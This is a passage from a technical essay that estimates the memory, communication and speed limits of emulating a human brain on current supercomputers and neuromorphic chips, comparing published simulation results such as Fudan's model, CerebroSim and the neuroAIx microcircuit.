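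Event-driven updating avoids most of this work. Between spikes, the changing quantities in a synapse model drift back to their resting values in a predictable way. If s is the distance from rest, then after a gap of Δ seconds:

new s = s × e<sup>−Δ/τ</sup>

The constant τ sets how quickly the synapse recovers. The computer can leave the synapse alone until a spike arrives and then catch up in one step, however long the gap was. Catching up and passing on the spike takes about 100 FLOP. At one spike a second, the new sum is:

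1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 100 FLOP × 1 spike per second = 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s

Adding 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> for the neurons gives 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

The total falls by a factor of 44, and the neurons now account for about 95% of it. They still need constant updates, because the Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no simple formula for calculating a neuron's later state directly. Tripling the average firing rate would raise the total by only about a tenth.

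Event-driven methods reduce computation here by skipping idle synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom were less hopeful about these methods because a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets an input every 0.1 millisecond on average. A computer that updated the neuron at every input would do so as often as one that used fixed time steps. They are right about neurons, but they already assume that idle synapses need no computation.

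Some of the saving is lost because processing spikes requires access to scattered places in memory and often communication with other chips. Djbinder expects an overall reduction by a factor of 10 to 50 and, after allowing for lasting plasticity, estimates a requirement of 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Nobody has measured the overhead at close to the scale of a human brain.

### Memory becomes the limit

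An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but the machine still has to store its state and have it ready for the next spike. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Learning rules need a record of each synapse's recent activity, which roughly doubles the total to 5 petabytes. Storing some values less precisely could reduce the total to about 3.5 petabytes.

In 2005, Izhikevich simulated 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. The cluster had far too little memory to store the connections, so the program regenerated them each time it used them. This works for wiring that follows a formula, but an emulation has to store the wiring of a real brain.

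Djbinder concludes that one real-time emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendix behind that range, so the table recalculates it by dividing the memory needed by the memory per chip. It also gives the result for newer chips: Nvidia's B300 and Rubin, with 288 gigabytes each, and AMD's MI455X, with 432.

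| Memory for the synapses | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB | Chips with 432 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 petabytes: includes learning | 62,500 | 17,400 | 11,600 |
| 3.5 petabytes: some values less precise | 43,800 | 12,200 | 8,100 |
| 2 petabytes: weaker synapses deleted | 25,000 | 6,900 | 4,600 |
| 1 petabyte: most synapses deleted | 12,500 | 3,500 | 2,300 |

An emulation that keeps all its synapses would need about 44,000 to 62,500 H100s, so most of djbinder's range depends on deleting some. The argument for deletion is that many synapses are so weak that losing them might not matter. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and a copy without half of the original's connections would hardly count as an emulation. For a model that keeps all its synapses, 8,000 to 17,000 of the newest chips is a fairer estimate.

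The number of synapses matters just as much. If a human brain has 10<sup>15</sup> of them, the high end of the usual range, every figure in the table rises about sixfold.

Adding memory to each chip reduces the number of chips needed only up to a point, because event-driven updating still has to move about 11 petabytes a second. Chips typically reach only 10 to 30% of their top reading speed when the data is scattered, so this would take 12,000 to 36,000 H100s or 4,500 to 14,000 B300s, close to the numbers needed for storage.

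At least one existing machine has enough memory in one place to hold the 3.5-petabyte model. Zanichelli and colleagues note that El Capitan, a US supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and runs at 1.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. It could run the model in real time with event-driven updating if the software were efficient, but would be at least eight times too slow with constant updating. Supercomputer memory has grown much more slowly than processing speed. El Capitan does about 42,400 times as many operations a second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

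3.5 petabytes is more than 17 times the 200 terabytes assumed in Cannell's 2011 essay. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested 8,000 to 10,000 terabytes, based on 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. Cannell allowed two bytes per synapse, which is plenty for storing its strength. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse's size carries at least 4.7 bits, which fits in a single byte. Most of the extra memory holds the address of the receiving neuron and the synapse's changing state.

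In Cannell's design, a memristor's position in a grid of wires would identify the two neurons it joined, so the machine wouldn't need to store an address for it. But a single grid with a crossing for every possible pair of neurons would have about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> crossings, more than 40 million for each synapse in the brain. A practical machine would use many smaller grids and have to route spikes between them, which would bring back much of the addressing the grid was meant to avoid.

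## How communication between chips limits the speed

The fourth premise of the speed argument is that faster components make a proportionally faster mind. A transistor can switch about a million times in the millisecond a neuron needs to respond. But a machine large enough to run a human brain model would have thousands of chips, and each would have to wait for spikes from the others and for data from its own memory. With the chips sold today, those delays would limit a human emulation to a few times real time.

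### Why extra chips stop helping

A computer has to simulate a brain's activity in order, because whether a neuron fires now depends on spikes that reached it a moment ago, which depended on still earlier ones. Thousands of chips can divide up the neurons and update them at the same time, but no chip can start on a later period of activity until the others have finished the earlier one.

Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, modelled the run time of a simulation on n processors. For one common way of exchanging spikes, it is:

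run time = α/n + β⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n

The first term is computation time, which shrinks as more processors share the work. The second is latency. The processors exchange spikes in rounds, and each round doubles the number of processors whose spikes each one has received, so 1,000 processors need ten rounds. The third is the time needed to move the data. With enough processors the first term almost disappears, but the second keeps growing, so beyond some point extra processors make the simulation slower.

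Real simulations slow down in this way. When Zenke and Gerstner spread a network of 4,000 neurons across four machines joined by Ethernet, the fastest of their programs ran more slowly than before. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, ran a model of a marmoset's cortex on NEST, a widely used simulator. Tripling the number of machines from 58 to 174 increased the run time from 72 seconds to 295.

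### The time budget for one step

If each step covers 0.1 millisecond of brain time, an emulation running at N times the brain's speed has 100/N microseconds of clock time to finish it. In that time, the chips have to update their neurons, deliver the spikes and be ready for the next step.

| Speed-up | Time for each step | Distance a signal can travel in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 20 kilometres |
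| 5 | 20 microseconds | 4 kilometres |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 200 metres |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 20 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 2 centimetres |

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured delay of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop across the network of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. At a speed-up of 93, one hop would take up the whole time step.

Djbinder's 2026 memo applies the budget to an emulation on 20,000 H100s. Each chip holds 4.3 million neurons, and a five-compartment neuron takes 345 operations per step:

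4.3 million neurons × 345 FLOP = 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per step

1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP ÷ (1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s) = about 11 microseconds

At five times real time, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for synapses and communication. At ten times real time, each step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the chips to finish updating the neurons. Djbinder therefore puts the maximum speed at about five times real time.

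This ceiling depends on the use of 16-bit numbers and on the number of chips. With 32-bit numbers, the same work takes 22 microseconds instead of 11, which makes a speed-up of five impossible. Physics would allow more chips, but Djbinder uses only as many as the memory requires because each extra chip makes the emulation more expensive to run. Adding chips would shorten the 11 microseconds but would also increase communication.

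### Distant chips can wait longer

The budget is strictest if every chip needs spikes from every other chip at every step. Spikes in living brains travel too slowly between areas to require this. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) cites measurements from macaques in which fibres between visual areas carried spikes at about 3.5 metres a second. At that speed, a spike takes several milliseconds to travel a few centimetres. In the paper's example, the shortest delay is 0.1 millisecond within an area of the cortex and 1 millisecond between areas.

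Simulators usually assign neurons to machines one at a time in rotation, which balances the load but spreads every brain area across the whole computer. All the machines then have to exchange spikes at every 0.1-millisecond step. Lober and colleagues instead keep each area's neurons together. Neurons within an area still exchange spikes at every step, but the computer as a whole has to exchange them only at every tenth step.

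They also found that the main cause of delay was waiting for the slowest machine, rather than moving data. In a model of macaque visual cortex, the communication phase took much longer than the same messages took in a standard network test, and most of the extra time was spent waiting. Spikes come in bursts, as *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) also describes, so some machines have more to do than others at any given step. When machines exchange data less often, their busy and quiet steps partly cancel out. If the variations are independent from step to step, ten steps take ten times as long on average but vary only √10, or about 3.2, times as much, so the waiting per step would fall by about two-thirds.

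The table combines djbinder's 11 microseconds, LineShine's 1.07 microseconds per hop and the rounds in Zenke and Gerstner's formula. The last column includes one hop between neighbouring chips at every step and a full exchange every tenth step. For 20,000 chips, the total is 11 + 1.07 + 1.6 = 13.7 microseconds per step, a speed-up of 7.3. The totals leave out the time needed to read synapses from memory and to transfer large amounts of data.

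| Chips | Speed-up with a full exchange at every step | Speed-up with a full exchange at every tenth step |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 200,000 | 4.9 | 24 |
| 1 million | 4.6 | 29 |

Biological delays therefore roughly double the speed of the smallest machine and help the larger ones much more. Even so, using fifty times as many chips makes the emulation only four times faster.

Better software could improve on these figures by sending messages while the processors compute. The CerebroSim program does this for a model of 86 billion neurons, in which spikes take 75.7 steps to arrive on average. It sends the urgent spikes first and uses spare moments to send the others early. The simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast this way as it did with a standard exchange. However, the team drew the delays from a statistical distribution instead of measuring them, so a real brain might allow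 less time to deliver spikes.

The method also requires each machine to have enough computation to do while messages are in transit. When the CerebroSim team spread a half-size brain over 18,432 machines instead of 9,216, efficiency fell from 93% to 71% because each machine had too little to compute in that time. Running one brain much faster would meet the same problem, because adding chips shortens the computation but not the time messages take to travel between machines.

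Another option, used in OACM, is for each machine to carry on as if it had received all the spikes it needs. If a spike arrives late, the machine restores the affected neurons to an earlier state and recomputes them. This let Feng, Zeng and colleagues synchronise the whole computer every 20 steps, which made their marmoset model up to 1.4 times faster than the program they had started from. Longer gaps between synchronisations caused more recomputation and brought no further gain.

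With network hops of 1.07 microseconds, neighbouring chips that had to exchange spikes every 0.1 millisecond of brain time could reach a speed-up of at most 93, even if software hid every other delay. Distant chips that had a full millisecond for each exchange could reach about 930. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore need a faster network, or a design that kept all the quickest connections inside single chips.

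### How far the signals have to travel

Faster switches would not shorten the travel time of the signals themselves. Chace's figure of two million holds only if signals travel no further in the machine than in a brain. If the machine is L metres across and its parts have the same layout as a 15-centimetre brain, the same signal speeds (100 metres a second in the brain and 200 million in the machine) give:

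greatest speed-up = (0.15 ÷ 100) ÷ (L ÷ 200,000,000) = 300,000 ÷ L

A machine 150 metres across could gain only 2,000, because its signals would have a thousand times as far to go.

The limit is higher for slower fibres. At 3.5 metres a second, a spike takes 43 milliseconds to cross the brain, so the 150-metre machine could keep up with these fibres at a speed-up of 57,000. But an emulation must also reproduce the fastest long pathways accurately, so 2,000 is the safer figure. If poor placement put two neurons with a delay of 1 millisecond between them on opposite sides of the machine, the limit would fall to about 1,300.

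In today's supercomputers, the electronics add more delay than the wires. A hop on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 214 metres along a wire. Designers can still reduce the delay from the electronics, but the speed of light limits how fast the signal can travel.

At a speed-up of a million, a millisecond of brain time lasts one nanosecond, and a signal covers 20 centimetres in that time. Neurons that are a millisecond apart in the brain would therefore have to be within 20 centimetres of each other in the machine. Twenty thousand separate chips would not fit in that space, but Cannell's single 0.4-square-metre layer of memristors could in principle, if engineers could divide it into stacked sheets and remove the heat. The million-fold claim therefore depends on extremely dense hardware as well as fast switches.

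### How many spikes the links can carry

Cannell estimated that about 100 gigabits a second flow between regions of the brain. That is what 100 billion neurons would produce if each fired once a second and each spike counted as one bit. Running the brain a million times faster multiplies the traffic by the same amount:

10<sup>11</sup> bits per second × 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> bits per second, or 100 petabits per second

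Cannell called this "staggering" and looked to optical links between chips to provide it. In the CerebroSim run, each of the 18,432 machines had 1.6 terabits a second of network capacity. Together they had 29.5 petabits a second, nearly a third of what Cannell's design needs. By that measure, existing links could support a speed-up of about 295,000.

One bit per spike is too few for such a network, though. In a brain, each axon carries spikes from only one neuron, so the receiving cell doesn't need a label. A shared link has to say which neuron fired, and it takes 37 bits to distinguish 86 billion neurons:

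86 billion neurons × 1 spike per second × 37 bits = 3.2 terabits per second

*A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) likewise puts the requirement at more than one terabit a second at normal speed. With 3.2 terabits a second, the largest speed-up falls to about 9,200 times, assuming each spike crosses the network only once. If an average spike had to be sent separately to 100 machines, the limit would be 92 times.

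Small messages also waste capacity. The average message in CerebroSim was 357 bytes, while a link may need about 8 kilobytes at a time to work at full speed. Feng and colleagues calculate that sending such messages one by one would use only 4.4% of the link's capacity, so their software bundles spikes that are going the same way.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured the brain's communication in a different unit. A standard test of supercomputers has them trace the links of a huge random network and counts traversed edges per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversed edge:

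1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> edges per second

The supercomputer record in 2014 was 0.23 × 10<sup>14</sup>, just above the bottom of that range. A million-fold speed-up would have required 800,000 to 28 million times that record.

These figures are far higher than Cannell's mainly because one spike reaches thousands of synapses. Most of that spreading out can happen after the spike reaches the right chip, so Cannell's number, with addresses added, is the better guide to traffic between chips. The AI Impacts estimate is closer to the total work of delivering spikes, much of which is reading memory.

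### Fetching synapses from memory

Ordinary computers keep memory separate from the processor, a design called the von Neumann architecture. Cannell hoped memristors would remove this weakness. An H100, for example, needs 27 milliseconds to read all of its fast memory once.

Even event-driven updating requires a lot of memory traffic. An average neuron in djbinder's model has about 2,000 outgoing synapses, and updating each one moves about 64 bytes, counting both reading and writing back. A single spike, whose address fits in five bytes, therefore moves about 126 kilobytes between memory and processor. At one spike per neuron per second, the total is the 11 petabytes, or 87 petabits, a second that event-driven updating requires. Conventional chips running at normal speed would need to move nearly as much data per second as Cannell's design would send between regions at a speed-up of a million.

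Memory bandwidth lowers djbinder's ceiling on speed. 20,000 H100s can read at most 60 petabytes a second, and only 6 to 18 when the data is scattered. If the model keeps all its synapses, memory alone limits it to between 0.5 and 1.6 times real time. In djbinder's case, deleting more than 40% of the synapses reduces the traffic to about 6 petabytes a second and allows one to three times real time. Nvidia's newer B300 reads memory more than twice as fast, so 20,000 of those might reach five times real time.

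Which of these limits matters most depends on the size of the computer. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) modelled several simulations of brain tissue and found that memory bandwidth mattered most on small clusters and network latency on large ones. Network capacity was never the main limit. Adding chips eases the memory limit, because each chip has its own memory, but it also brings the machine closer to the latency limit.

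Some designers reduce the distance between memory and processor instead. In *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, Lindqvist and Podobas (2024) ran a model of a small patch of cortex slightly faster than real time on one chip whose circuits can be rewired for a particular task. The memory on the chip was the bottleneck. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 rewirable chips that fetch synapse data before they need it. Extra links between distant chips reduce the number of hops a message takes.

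Neuromorphic chips go further and build memory and computation into the same circuits. Only the spike's address then has to travel, and the 126 kilobytes stay in place. Memory close to a processor is fast, but its capacity is limited because it takes up space on the chip. A brain model with petabytes of synapses would therefore have to spread over many more chips, so the machine would be larger and its signals would have further to travel.

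### A thousand copies instead of one fast mind

Cannell has since argued that clusters of graphics chips are better at running many minds than one fast mind. Suppose that an artificial neural network the size of a brain needs 1,000 chips just to store its connections. The chips spend most of their time fetching connection strengths, but once they have fetched one, they can use it for many copies of the network in almost no extra time. The cluster could run about 1,000 copies at the speed of a brain, but none of them any faster. A million chips would run about 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 different minds, rather than one mind at 1,000 times the speed.

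The H100's specifications support the general point. Its matrix circuits can do about 330 operations in the time the chip takes to read one byte. Each copy of the network uses a connection strength for one multiplication and one addition. If each strength is stored in two bytes, the chip could do this for about 330 copies in the time it takes to read the next strength. Cannell concludes that only hardware that merges memory with processing could run a brain-sized network at high speed.

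Emulations would gain much less from sharing memory fetches. At one spike a second, a neuron fires in only one of every 10,000 steps. Among 1,000 copies, two would hardly ever need the same synapse at the same step, so a chip could seldom use one fetch for both. The copies' synapse strengths would also diverge as they learned from different experiences. Each additional emulation would therefore need nearly as much hardware as the first.

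Even so, the same hardware can produce more total thought by running several copies than by running one faster emulation. By the estimates in the table of chips and exchanges, 200,000 chips could run one emulation at 24 times real time, or ten at 7.3 times real time each. The ten together would produce 73 hours of thought per clock hour instead of 24.

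## How fast brain simulations run today

No simulation at the scale of a human brain has come close to real time. The fastest with a reported speed takes 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Small networks run much faster, and researchers have run a model of one square millimetre of cortex 20 times faster than real time.

### Models the size of a human brain

Fudan University's model has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics chips. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues measured its speed at three average firing rates.

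| Spikes per neuron per second | Clock time for one second of brain time | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 | 65 seconds | 0.015 |
| About 15 | 78.8 seconds | 0.013 |
| About 30 | 118.8 seconds | 0.008 |

Schons gives a factor of 1/120, the slowest of the three. From the first row to the last, the number of spikes more than quadruples, but the time less than doubles. A straight-line fit suggests that the model spends about 50 seconds on work that doesn't depend on spikes, such as updating every neuron's voltage. If the neurons fired about once a second, as real ones probably do on average, the model would still run about 50 times slower than real time.

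*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model also advanced in steps of 1 millisecond. With the more common step of 0.1 millisecond, it would need ten times as many updates and would probably run 500 to 650 times slower than real time. When the team compared the 1-millisecond steps with steps a thousand times shorter, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% over one second of brain time, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs.

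The wiring came from brain scans, not from a connectome. The team scanned the project's leader, Jianfeng Feng, and divided the brain into about 24,000 voxels, each 3 millimetres on a side. The amount of grey matter in a voxel determined how many neurons it got. The team used diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to estimate the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another. The software then drew the individual connections at random. An average voxel holds 3.6 million neurons, and the scans can't show which of them connect or which way signals travel along a fibre.

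Lu and colleagues list other simplifications. Neurons in the cortex received about 1,000 synapses each, compared with as many as 10,000 in a real brain. The model had no synaptic delays and no learning. Its simulated MRI signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with those recorded from a real brain at rest, but only after the team had adjusted the synapses to fit those recordings. They did the fitting on a version with 200 million neurons, then used the results to set up the full model. If two models whose sizes differ 430-fold can produce nearly the same scans, matching the scans is weak evidence that the individual neurons behave like those in the real brain.

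CerebroSim, the program that ran on the LineShine supercomputer in 2026, has the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion. The main part of the run took roughly 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues don't say how much brain time it covered, so nobody can calculate a speed-up factor from their figures. The simulation's wiring also comes from MRI, and its synapses are fixed. The program can save memory by regenerating its random connections, which an emulation can't do.

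Reports about JUPITER, a German exascale supercomputer (one that can do at least 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second), have been more optimistic than the evidence. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* (*Futurism*) that researchers had demonstrated that JUPITER could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), extrapolated that figure from other machines.

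The largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 graphics chips of an Italian supercomputer. To estimate what larger networks would require, they had four chips each build their share of a huge network without building the rest. This is a sensible way to check whether the network would fit in memory and how long it would take to set up. But no spikes passed through the network, so the test can't show how fast it would run.

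### Mouse and monkey cortex

In November 2025, researchers in Japan and the United States announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model has about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Its neurons are far more detailed than Fudan's. Each has a branching shape divided into many compartments, and the model calculates the ion flow and voltage in each compartment. The run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 machines.

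The announcement by the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data, gives no figure for how fast the simulation runs compared with real time. Its comparison to "watching biology in real time" describes how lifelike the activity looks and isn't a measurement of speed. The 2006 model with 22 million six-compartment neurons ran 5,942 times slower than real time. Fugaku is far more powerful than the computer used then, but the neurons simulated on it are also more detailed, so the 2006 result is a poor guide to its speed.

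Golosio and colleagues ran a simpler model of part of a monkey's brain about 15 times slower than real time. The model covers one square millimetre of each of 32 areas of macaque cortex involved in vision, with 4.13 million point neurons and 24.2 billion synapses in total. It has almost as many synapses as the mouse cortex, but it needed only 32 graphics chips, one per area. The speed varied from run to run because the model's activity comes in bursts.

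### A square millimetre of cortex

Most speed records use one network, the cortical microcircuit, which represents the neurons under one square millimetre of sensory cortex. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published it online in 2012. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) describes how it became the standard test for brain simulators. The network has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and simulations usually advance it in steps of 0.1 millisecond.

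A microcircuit is large enough to be hard to simulate. *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) reports that each neuron connects to an average of 3,873 others, and that the most connected one has 6,749 connections. The first attempt on SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic computer from the University of Manchester, ran 20 times slower than real time. By 2019 it could simulate ten seconds of activity in exactly ten seconds. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* reports that the best supercomputer software at the time ran three times slower than real time, and the best software for graphics chips two times slower.

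Ordinary computers soon caught up. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) ran the microcircuit faster than real time on a single conventional supercomputer node. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* later reported running it four times faster than real time on IBM's INC-3000, which has 432 reconfigurable chips.

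The fastest result is 20 times real time, which Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023) report in *neuroAIx-Framework*. Their neuroAIx cluster uses 35 rewirable chips, a twelfth as many as IBM's machine. It runs 400 times as fast as the first SpiNNaker attempt with the same model. At that speed, the cluster has 5 microseconds to compute each step.

Smaller machines can now run faster than real time too. Al Hafiz and Podobas reached 1.2 times real-time speed with two rewirable chips, and Lindqvist and Podobas reached about 1.3 times with a single chip in 2024.

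Neuroscientists want fast simulations mainly to study learning and development, which take hours or days. Simulating a day of brain activity takes 72 minutes at 20 times real time, but would take 65 days at the Fudan model's best speed.

### Chips that imitate neurons physically

Analogue neuromorphic chips can run much faster than any of these machines because they don't calculate a neuron's voltage step by step. Each artificial neuron is a small circuit whose voltage obeys roughly the same equation as a real one. How quickly the voltage leaks away depends on the circuit's resistance, R, and its capacitance, C, which is its ability to store charge:

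T = R × C

A brain cell might have a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If engineers build a neuron circuit on a chip with a time constant of 20 microseconds, it goes through the same changes 1,000 times faster. All the neurons on the chip change at once, so adding more of them doesn't slow the chip down.

The BrainScaleS chips from Heidelberg University work in this way and are designed to run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. The university's earlier chip, with 384 neurons, ran about 100,000 times faster. These speed-ups in working hardware are good evidence that a neuron's behaviour is not tied to the brain's pace.

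It is much less clear that a large network could run this fast. At 384 neurons per chip, the microcircuit alone would need about 200 chips, and spikes would have to travel between them. At a speed-up of 1,000, even a single hop across a network like LineShine's would take too long for the spikes that must arrive soonest. A digital simulator can pause until a late spike arrives, but an analogue circuit can't easily do so because its voltages keep changing.

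Wiring is another difficulty, because engineers have to set the number of inputs per neuron when they design the chip. Kauth and colleagues note that many earlier simulation systems allow for about 1,000 synapses per neuron and lose much of their performance when a model needs more. Giving each neuron more inputs would take up more of the chip and leave room for fewer neurons.

Digital neuromorphic chips are more flexible. Researchers have put the fruit fly's connectome on Intel's Loihi 2, which shows that such chips can handle the irregular wiring of a real animal. But the fly model has only about 50 million synapses, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). That is roughly 400 per neuron, about a tenth as many as in the microcircuit. The SpiNNaker team expected their machine to keep running in real time as networks grew, because it was built to carry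 spikes. But their published result covers one microcircuit, and a human brain has more than a million times as many neurons.

### Does speed fall with size?

The table lists the measured speeds, from the largest network to the smallest. Several of the older results come from a survey by Lu and colleagues.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron type and time step | Hardware | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
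| Human brain, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point, 1 ms | 14,012 graphics chips | 0.008 to 0.015 |
| Human brain, CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 18,432 machines of LineShine | Not stated |
| Human-sized cerebellum | 68 billion | Not stated | Point, 0.1 ms | 82,944 machines of the K computer | 0.0024 |
| Network based on a macaque brain | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Point, 1 ms | IBM Blue Gene/Q | 0.0026 |
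| Sheet of cortex | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point, 0.1 ms | 63,504 machines of the K computer | 0.0031 |
| NEST test network | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point, 0.1 ms | 82,944 machines of the K computer | 0.0004 |
| Cat-sized cerebellum | 1 billion | Not stated | Point, 1 ms | 1,280 processors | 1.3 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Multi-compartment | 145,728 machines of Fugaku | Not stated |
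| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Point | 32 graphics chips | 0.07 |
| Microcircuit, SpiNNaker | 77,000 | 300 million | Point, 0.1 ms | Neuromorphic chips | 1 |
| Microcircuit, NeuroRing | 77,000 | 300 million | Point, 0.1 ms | 2 rewirable chips | 1.2 |
| Microcircuit, IBM | 80,000 | 300 million | Point, 0.1 ms | 432 rewirable chips | 4 |
| Microcircuit, neuroAIx | 77,000 | 300 million | Point, 0.1 ms | 35 rewirable chips | 20 |

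Small networks generally run faster, but other factors also affect speed. The model of a cat's cerebellum ran faster than real time despite having a billion neurons. Most neurons in the cerebellum have few synapses, and its layout is regular enough for a computer to divide it into tiles. The simulation also used long time steps.

The speeds of the largest models depend partly on how many updates they make for each second of brain time. Japan's K computer had to make 10,000 to simulate a sheet of cortex, and each took 32 milliseconds. Fudan's machine made only 1,000, at 65 milliseconds each, for a model with 14 times as many neurons. Fudan's simulation therefore ran about five times as fast, even though each update took about twice as long.

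A better way to compare machines is to count synaptic events, each of which is one spike arriving at one synapse:

speed-up factor = chips × events per chip per second ÷ (synapses × spikes per neuron per second)

At 15 spikes a second, Fudan's model has about 7.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> events per second of brain time. Simulating that second took 78.8 seconds, so each chip handled about 650 million events per second of clock time. The microcircuit has roughly a billion events per second of brain time. neuroAIx ran it at 20 times real time on 35 chips, so each chip handled about 570 million events per second of clock time. NeuroRing's two chips handled about 600 million each.

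These machines are very different, and the agreement is partly luck. IBM's INC-3000 processed only about 9 million events per chip. Still, the figures suggest that neuroAIx runs its model 1,600 times faster than Fudan mainly because each of its chips handles far fewer synapses, about 9 million compared with 3.4 billion on each of Fudan's.

Spreading a human-sized model over more chips could reduce the load on each one. At 600 million events per second per chip, a brain with 170 trillion synapses and one spike per neuron per second would need about 280,000 chips to run in real time. That estimate is optimistic, because updating the neurons takes a larger share of the time when they spike less. Scaling up Fudan's machine to make up for its 50-fold slowdown gives about 700,000 chips. An H100 reads memory about three times as fast as one of Fudan's chips, so the range might fall to between 90,000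 and 230,000 H100s. Even the low end is more than the 44,000 to 62,500 H100s needed just to hold the model in memory. The speed-based estimates assume that chips lose no time to communication as their number grows.

### What holds the big machines back

The largest simulations use very little of their computers' arithmetic power. Each of Fudan's chips could do about 9 trillion operations a second, but no part of the calculation that Lu and colleagues measured exceeded about 2% of that. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about 1% of its machines' theoretical maximum. The mouse cortex simulation used about 2% of Fugaku's capacity, according to figures that Feng and colleagues cite.

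Most of the remaining capacity went unused because the chips were waiting for data from memory or spikes from other chips. The brain's uneven wiring makes these waits longer. In Fudan's model, the voxel with the most outgoing connections had 35 times as many as the one with the fewest.

Lu and colleagues tested how much the brain's structure slows a simulation. They compared a brain-like network with an artificial one that had the same number of neurons and synapses, but in which each voxel connected only to two neighbours. The artificial network ran significantly faster. Placing strongly connected neurons on the same chip recovered some of the lost speed and cut the heaviest traffic between chips by up to about half.

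The simulations use little of the chips' arithmetic power, so the same chips could do far more if engineers could get data to the processors faster. A 50-fold speedup would bring Fudan's simplified model to about real time, which is still a million times slower than the mind in Cannell's argument.

### Fast networks and fast emulations

The microcircuit runs fast but does not closely resemble anyone's brain. It has four layers, each with one group of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, and all the neurons follow the same equations. The software connects neurons at random, using a table of 64 connection probabilities, one for each pairing of the eight groups. The model's creators kept the neurons simple to learn how the network's structure shapes its activity. A programmer can specify the whole model in fewer than 400 lines of code.

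An emulation would need measured connections, varied cells and synapses that change through learning. Adding some of these might barely slow the simulation. When researchers replaced the simple neurons on IBM's machine with more complicated point neurons, the speed fell by no more than a few percent. A simulation with a measured wiring diagram also needn't run slower than one with a random diagram and the same number of synapses, as long as the machine has room to store the measured diagram and the traffic is no more uneven.

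Other details would require much greater computing resources. A multi-compartment neuron can need thousands of times as much computation as a point neuron. With learning rules, the machine must write new values to its synapses as well as read them, and it can't regenerate the connections from a formula. Kauth and colleagues describe larger networks, multi-compartment neurons and long-term learning as goals for the next generation of simulators. The microcircuit's speed-up of 20 therefore can't be assumed for an emulation of the same square millimetre.

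The missing details also affect what the network does. Real cortex has several kinds of inhibitory neuron, while the microcircuit has one. Plesser and colleagues report that the microcircuit's spontaneous activity changed significantly when Antonio Roque's group in Brazil gave each of its populations its own type of neuron. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who works on simulators for graphics chips, made a similar point about much larger models. Tangermann quotes him as saying that researchers may be able to build simulations as large as a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

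## Energy, cost and the end of Moore's law

Cannell's argument was meant to work even if transistors never improved again. That has become a realistic prospect, because each new generation of chips now brings much smaller gains than it once did. A builder limited to the transistors of 2026 could still speed up an emulation by redesigning the machine around them. But running faster requires more power, all of which turns into heat.

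### Where chips stand in 2026

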